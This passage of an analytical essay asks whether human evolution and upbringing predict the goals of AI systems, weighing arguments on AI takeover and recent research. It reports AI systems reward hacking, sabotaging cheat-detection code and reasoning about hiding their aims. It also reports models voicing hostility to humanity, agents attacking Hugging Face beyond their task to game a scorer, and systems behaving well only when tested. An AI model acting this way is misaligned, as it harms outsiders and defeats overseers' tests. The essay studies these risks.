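Sparing people could also require a sacrifice larger than a billionth for a while. In the comments under Soares's post, Christiano called conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Expanding a few days sooner would gain AI systems almost nothing collectively, but it could decide which of them won. A system that would spare people in peacetime might use their land and energy during a war, much as hungry people eat animals they would otherwise leave alone.

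### Whether slight care is enough

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even an AI that cared slightly about people would help them. They imagine an AI that devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", and illustrate three ways this could go wrong, without predicting any of them. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, however much people came to hate them. Or it might move everyone's mind into a computer, where the first people to master the system would become permanent dictators.

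They also argue that a weak preference for something doesn't guarantee it a small share of the agent's resources. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might alter them, just as nature lovers might remove the parasites from nature. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares explained why an agent might not preserve the original even if doing so took very few resources. If something very similar is better by the agent's standards and takes the same resources, the agent will choose that instead.

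The history of cattle fits this account well. Cattle descend from the aurochs, a large and dangerous wild ox. People bred a smaller and calmer animal that gave them more of what they wanted, and there are now more than a billion cattle. The aurochs died out in the seventeenth century, even though humans might have honestly told an alien who asked that they liked it enough to keep it around.

Christiano thinks this misdescribes how helping usually works. He imagines a weaker species that can communicate clearly and is waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes that humans, who have nothing to gain from killing them, will leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain that humans will remake their society in a way they would find as bad as murder. Christiano finds the second prediction implausible because ordinary helpers drop a plan that the people they are helping hate. Respecting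 someone's wishes usually includes letting them run their own life, and avoiding killing them doesn't require a complete theory of their deepest values.

This is a good reply to the example of the aurochs, which couldn't tell anyone what it wanted, and on survival in general. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that the wish not to die is so simple and widespread that almost any attempt to work out what people want should detect it. But the same participant noted that people often do a lot to save an endangered species and almost nothing for its individual members. An AI might likewise preserve humanity without caring much about anyone alive today.

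Humans have a mixed record when the weaker side can speak. The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal, shoot arrows at most people who land there. India could easily overpower them, but it forbids outsiders to approach the island, so the islanders live much as they seem to want to. India gives up very little by leaving them alone.

Canada's government, by contrast, sent Indigenous children to boarding schools for more than a century, where staff tried to replace their languages and customs. Some parents hid their children from the officials who came to collect them, so the government almost certainly knew that parents objected. Many of the people involved believed they were helping, but thousands of children died at the schools. Christiano's rule about helpers is therefore much less reliable when the helpers are sure they know better.

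## What the human case suggests about AI goals

The fourth premise is that AI training is relevantly similar to the processes that shaped people. If this is false, we would learn little about AI from people, however kind they are. Developers train a language model in several stages, and some stages resemble human development much more than others.

### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, a network predicts each next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, from the words before it. Its penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the word that actually came next. If a story says that a nurse held a frightened child's hand, a network that gave "hand" a probability of 60% gets a penalty of about 0.5, and one that gave it 5% gets about 3. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the penalty.

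To keep its penalty for prediction errors low over trillions of words, the network needs a good understanding of what people want, fear and regret. It can do this without any sympathy for them, because it has to predict a torturer's next sentence as accurately as a nurse's.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the system attempts a task several times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose one of four attempts at a programming problem passes the tests and scores 1, while the others score 0. A common method compares each score with the average, 0.25, so it strengthens the successful attempt in proportion to 0.75 and weakens each of the others in proportion to 0.25. An attempt that passes by tampering with the tests gets the same boost as an honest solution. Developers call such cheating reward hacking.

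Many developers also train a model's character. They write down traits they want, such as honesty and concern for the user, collect many answers from the model, and reinforce those that best fit them. By this point the network can write in almost anyone's voice, so character training mostly selects one voice and makes it more consistent.

### Two ways to compare evolution with training

People who compare these stages with human history disagree about which part of that history corresponds to training.

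| In the human case | If evolution is like AI training | If evolution is like the researchers' design work |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training run | Choosing the network's structure, data and scoring rules |
| A lifetime of learning | What the finished system learns and does in use | The training run |
| Innate drives | Part of what training produces | The scoring rules |
| An adult's goals | The goals the system pursues once circumstances change | The goals of the finished system |
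| Prediction | Goals have little to do with the score, as human goals have little to do with fitness | Goals grow out of rewards and experience, as they do in childhood |

The condom story compares evolution to AI training. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution is much more like designing an AI system than training one. He was responding to Soares's idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system suddenly becomes far more capable and its good behaviour doesn't keep up.

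Pope pointed out that evolution and learning work at very different speeds. A brain that updated only twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Then the animal dies, nearly everything it learned disappears, and selection slightly changes the mix of genes. Nobody trains a neural network by running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and making one small change to the starting conditions.

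On this view, contraception is a poor example of how a trained system can go wrong when its circumstances change. A modern woman has a new brain that learned from a modern childhood, so comparing her with her ancestors means comparing two training runs on different data. The usual account instead treats people as a single system that evolution trained in one environment and that then misbehaved in another.

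Pope concluded that evolution is no guide to AI goals. He imagined a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Those explosions would give other manufacturers no reason to worry that their own cars tend to explode.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that he would certainly want to know if the world's leading carmaker had been using landmines, because it would affect how much he trusted companies to avoid obvious dangers. He also found Pope's picture less comforting than Pope did, because if a mind's goals depend on the details of its training, developers who keep changing the data and methods can't assume that the next system will turn out like the last. Pope answered that goals have to come from somewhere, and that developers choose the data and rewards directly, which evolution never could.

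Mowshowitz's best point was that if people had turned out to consciously pursue genetic fitness, it would seem crazy not to become more hopeful about AI. People don't, so the human case must count at least slightly against that hope.

This logic is correct, but the effect may be tiny. Suppose people had a 99% chance of pursuing goals other than fitness if AI training usually produces goals unrelated to its score (the gloomy view), and a 95% chance if it doesn't (the hopeful view), because evolution's indirect methods make that outcome likely anyway. Seeing people pursue other goals then favours the gloomy view by only 99 to 95, or about 1.04 to 1. Seeing them live for fitness would have favoured the hopeful view by 5 to 1. Both writers could therefore be right. Replacing the 95% with 50% would raise the ratio for the gloomy view to about 2 to 1, which is still modest.

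The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit criticized Pope's biology as somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals do pass on what they learn, for example by letting their young watch them. In parts of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit thinks the decisive event in human history may have been the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas spread and compete much as genes do, but faster. He argued that because nobody understands that event well, nobody can be confident that AI development has no equivalent.

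Most of Kulveit's objection concerns how suddenly AI systems might become capable. On goals, he still thought it reasonable to compare genes shaping brains to a training process producing an agent, but he added that evolution had kept the brains of every species except humans mostly aligned with their genes. If he is right, a mismatch isn't the normal result even for evolution, and we need to explain why capable, cultured minds are the exception.

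Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, revived the case against the evolutionary comparison in a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They wrote it for the website of Mechanize, the AI company they founded, so they have a stake in the answer. They accept that natural selection and network training both adjust something step by step to improve a score, but they see little similarity beyond that. Selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They consider a brain's own learning the closer parallel, and there you do get what you train for, in the sense that someone who grows up where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

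The point about fine control is strong, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. Finer control should make a system's behaviour fit its score more closely. If the score rewards undetected cheating, finer control will make the system better at cheating. The lending example is also favourable because a whole society agrees on the lesson, and the couple who hoped for a devout doctor had less success.

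A commenter in a related discussion pointed out that people's goals differ both from what would maximize their genetic fitness and from what would maximize their own future reward, which is why hardly anyone wants an electrode stimulating their brain's reward system. So even if training is like a childhood, we should expect some gap between a system's goals and its score, though it is likely to be smaller and easier to predict than the gap between people's goals and genetic fitness.

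Childhood is the better comparison for AI goals, because childhood and AI training are both learning processes. It also helps the argument from the human case, since there have been billions of childhoods. But in this comparison, the scoring rules used in training correspond to a child's innate drives, and nobody has designed scoring rules that do what a baby's social drives do.

### Differences between AI training and the human case

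Natural selection couldn't make early humans care about inclusive fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that language models, by contrast, learn what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty mean very early in their training on human text. Later training can therefore attach a goal to a concept the model already has. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand an idea without being motivated by it, but thinks early understanding makes human concepts more likely to shape the system's goals.

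This favours the hopeful side, though less than it might seem, because an agent can understand a value without holding it. A con artist, for example, understands honesty very well. Human text includes many con artists, and many stories in which machines turn on their makers.

Developers also try to produce systems that behave well, and they can test a system and train it again, while evolution had no intentions. This difference should help too, provided the tests work. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a dangerous system, safe systems always pass the tests, and the tests catch 90% of the dangerous ones. If developers discard every system that fails, only about 1.1% of those they release will be dangerous. But if dangerous systems can usually recognize a test and behave well during it, so that the tests catch only 10% of them, the figure is about 9.1%, and testing would make developers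 more confident while barely reducing the risk.

Carlsmith notes that people never tried to deceive evolution about how they would use condoms. An AI system might have a reason to deceive its developers, since it could expect them to retrain it if they discovered its goals. He therefore thinks developers must rule out this kind of scheming before they can trust what they learn from tests.

AI systems' lack of human social drives counts against the argument from the human case. Byrnes wants to use human moral and social drives as a starting point for aligning a future AI that learns like a brain, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he says that nobody has yet worked out what code would produce good motives. Training an AI to imitate human writing might substitute for these drives. People who imitate kindness sometimes become kind, but on Byrnes's account children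 imitate others because innate drives make them want to. A network imitates human writing because doing so lowers its training penalty, and the same process would train it to imitate a railway timetable.

Christiano found the last difference the strongest. Humans were "optimized while they were dumb", but developers keep training AI systems after the systems become smart. If kindness is a handicap for a powerful agent, humans may not have had enough time to lose it.

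Some arithmetic shows how much the time could matter. Suppose a kind variant leaves 0.1% fewer copies than its rival in each round of selection. There have been about 480 human generations since people began farming some 12,000 years ago, and over that time the ratio of kind to unkind variants would fall to

0.999^480 ≈ 62% of its original value

After 10,000 rounds it would be about 0.005%. Training a network isn't a contest between gene variants, so these numbers don't apply to it, but a slight, steady pressure against kindness could reduce it much more in a long training run than it has in people so far.

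Whether this pressure exists depends on what developers reward. A system that answers worried patients may well score higher if it cares about them, or at least acts as though it does. A system that develops software alone for a week, graded by a program that checks only whether the software works, gains nothing from caring about anyone. Systems are doing more and more of this kind of work, so the difference probably matters more now than when Christiano raised it in 2023.

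### Whether strange drives would lead to catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares think the differences are large enough that AI systems will end up with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training. According to Carlsmith's reconstruction of their book, such a system will most want a world that people would consider worthless. A superintelligent system could take over and create that world, so they conclude that building one with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

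Barnett and colleagues complain that the book offers almost no evidence for the strange drives. Its online supplement lists six kinds of bad behaviour by existing models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks, flattery, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are distinctly human, since many people cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person.

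They are right that the list is poor evidence of alien minds. That is little comfort, though, because a system with Hitler's goals would be a catastrophe whether or not anyone called it human-like. They add that such behaviour is rare, as it is among people. But its rarity among people is reassuring partly because a bad person usually has little power, whereas developers may run millions of copies of a single AI system. A commenter on their essay similarly expected a high risk of disaster if any one person became superintelligent.

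Barnett and colleagues also argue that we shouldn't suspect hidden motives without evidence. If a co-worker brings in home-made biscuits, nobody assumes they are poisoned. That is sensible because we have long experience of how co-workers behave. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers reward chatbots for friendliness, so a chatbot would appear friendly whatever its goals were. Friendly behaviour in situations that training didn't cover is better evidence, and Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people see it every day.

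Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He thinks critics often count bad incidents as evidence that alignment is hard but refuse to count the absence of incidents as evidence that it is easy. He says the AI systems that have sought power so far have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task or staying helpful. He had not yet seen a worrying case of an AI seeking power for a truly strange long-term goal. He still finds it plausible that AI motives are alien underneath, so he asks what would follow if they were.

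He answers that strange motives need not produce catastrophic behavior on the inputs that matter. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make when someone alters a picture to fool them, but many are reliable enough for ordinary use, even on pictures unlike those they were trained on. Similarly, an AI system could have strange reasons for refusing to deceive its developers and still refuse whenever it had a chance to deceive them.

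Carlsmith describes a choice to go rogue in terms of what the system stands to gain and what holds it back. As a rough simplification, a system will try to seize power if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*

where *p* is its chance of success, *G* is what the power would be worth to it, *F* is how bad failure would be, *I* is its aversion to the act itself, and *S* is the value of its best permitted option. Suppose success is certain, *G* is 30 and *S* is 20. If the system's aversion is 15, it will obey, because 30 − 15 is less than 20. If it finds a route to power that its aversion doesn't cover, *I* drops to zero and it will take that route.

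Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many drives will almost certainly have at least one that is open-ended, so it will always want a little more matter and energy. This has the same form as Christiano's argument that a mind with many parts will probably have at least one part that is kind. With enough independent parts, both conclusions are close to certain, so whether people survive depends on how much weight each part has when the parts conflict.

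Carlsmith objects that a slight wish for power is enough to make an AI take over only if doing so is very easy and safe for it. Otherwise, a modest aversion can outweigh the wish. Unintended drives may also be easy to satisfy, according to *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*. Its leading example is a system that wants a high score, which developers could give it at almost no expense. That would help with present systems, but a system that wanted to be certain of its score forever might find a great deal of power useful.

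The aversions Carlsmith has in mind apply to actions rather than results. An honest person may refuse to tell a lie now even if refusing means telling five later. Much human restraint seems to work this way. Most people who would never kill a stranger haven't calculated what the stranger's life is worth to them, and they would refuse even if someone showed them that the killing was worth it.

A firm rule like this could protect people even from a system with no kindness at all, so it adds to the argument from the human case. But it protects them only from acts that the system recognizes as forbidden. A rule against killing might not stop it from covering farmland with solar panels until food ran short. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system working hard towards a long-term result may find ways around its rules, and that unfamiliar motives make its behaviour harder to predict. He is more optimistic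 than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he too thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange minds that are smarter than people. When he wrote the essay, he was about to join Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

### Narrow training and hostility to people

Experiments on existing models offer some evidence of how easily a system's apparent goals change. In the best known, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of examples containing only insecure computer code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a quick way to make money, and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

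The bad code seems to have mattered less than what it implied about its author. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the model learned to write the code without becoming broadly hostile. One explanation is that a network learns to imitate villains during pretraining, and examples of a programmer secretly harming users make it more likely to imitate them in any context. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers still dispute this explanation.

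Even fine-tuning on harmless examples can produce a small share of misaligned answers. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 150 times each, and had another AI model grade the answers. The first model gave 918 coherent answers, of which 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. The second gave 1,039, of which 47 (4.5%) were misaligned. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. A misaligned answer in these studies is often just harmful advice, so hostility to humanity as a whole must be rarer.

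Domingues and colleagues measured hostility separately. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets each and tested them with 3,202 prompts, including roughly 400 on anti-human sentiment. If a model showed some behaviour at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its shift is

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

so a rise from 10% to 55% counts as 0.5. The average shift in anti-human sentiment ranged from 0.000 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.462 for Ministral-3-14B. Six of the eight models had shifts of at least 0.23.

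The prompts deliberately targeted each behaviour, so these numbers don't measure how often a model turns hostile in ordinary conversations. A model could also score badly by agreeing with something it would never have brought up. Models trained on good answers to the same fine-tuning prompts showed almost no shift, so the bad examples probably caused the change. On the original eight questions, however, the average misalignment rate across these eight models rounded to zero after training on insecure code. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may explain part of its high score.

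*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, but they tested no model with more than 70 billion. The two newest models they tested shifted least, perhaps because newer training makes models more robust. Another possible reason for Qwen3.8-27B is that the fine-tuning method suited its unusual design poorly.

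Researchers have found several ways to remove or prevent most of the effect. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early prevents misalignment in most cases and keeps over 90% of the performance. When developers can't stop early, making each training adjustment smaller removes about three-quarters of the misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), where good and bad training alternated, 40 good examples sharply reduced a model's misaligned answers.

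Some remedies may only hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which models given such remedies passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the training that had made them misbehave. Better pretraining wasn't enough either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining text differed in its coverage of AI, including one that saw extra text about well-behaved AI systems. Some started out much better behaved than others, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

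These results weaken the comparison with upbringing. A man who takes a job writing shoddy code may become a worse programmer, but he doesn't start calling for human extinction, and 40 examples of good conduct rarely reform a criminal. The apparent goals of current models seem to change much more easily than an adult's. That ought to worry anyone who hopes training on human text will give AI systems lasting human decency, but it also means developers can correct a bad result more easily than parents can.

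These hostile statements are still not reliable reports of the models' goals. A model produces each answer partly by chance, so the same model may call for eradication once and give sensible advice the next nine times. Domingues and colleagues report that Gupta and colleagues found the misalignment rate changes substantially when a different grader scores identical answers or when the cutoff moves. A network trained on thousands of stories about evil machines can also write such a machine's speech without planning anything. For the same reason, a model's assurance that it loves humanity is weak evidence too. A system's actions when it has tools and a task should be better evidence of its goals.

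### Cheating, and the attack on Hugging Face

In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid tested whether reward hacking could have similarly broad effects. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did things that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating and reasoning about how to hide its aims. Later training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in them, but it continued to misbehave in longer programming tasks.

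The most effective remedy was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct didn't develop, probably because cheating with permission doesn't imply a bad character. In a separate study of this method, known as inoculation prompting, Anthropic warned that it can be hard to tell in advance which instructions will work, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

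This is closer to the argument's concerns than the insecure code, because developers do use reinforcement learning on programming tasks and do leave loopholes by accident. It also gives pretraining a larger role than either side's evolutionary account does. The model seems to have drawn on human ideas about what kind of person cheats, and the result depended on whether those ideas applied.

A real incident in July 2026 shows a different kind of harm. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which use software tools on their own, could exploit security flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart, and it mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face,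 a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked. They wanted to pass their test, and Hugging Face looked like a place to find clues. They could have had this motive without being hostile to the company or anyone else. Ignorance doesn't explain the attack either, because agents joined even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned task. Their conduct resembles that of the developer who clears a forest because people's homes there are in the way of his road.

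The incident shows that learning from a vast amount of human text, followed by a developer's efforts to instil good conduct, didn't stop hundreds of agents from harming outsiders for a test score. It isn't evidence that the agents would have killed anyone. Many people who would break into a computer would never hurt its owner, and an AI system may also treat those two acts very differently.

The agents treated one another better. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group, and some warned newcomers away from information that they thought would disqualify them. This looks like the human habit of being generous to one's own side while attacking another. The agents may also have helped each other because they were built from the same few models and were working towards the same kind of score.

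METR's investigation was limited because its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The agents' written reasoning also may not accurately reflect why they acted, though it is harder to dismiss than a villain's speech because the agents then did what they had discussed.

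A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* quoted the case of an agent that, unlike some others, decided not to join in another agent's actions because it reasoned that they were malicious. The reader wanted to know the agent's name so that people could honour it.
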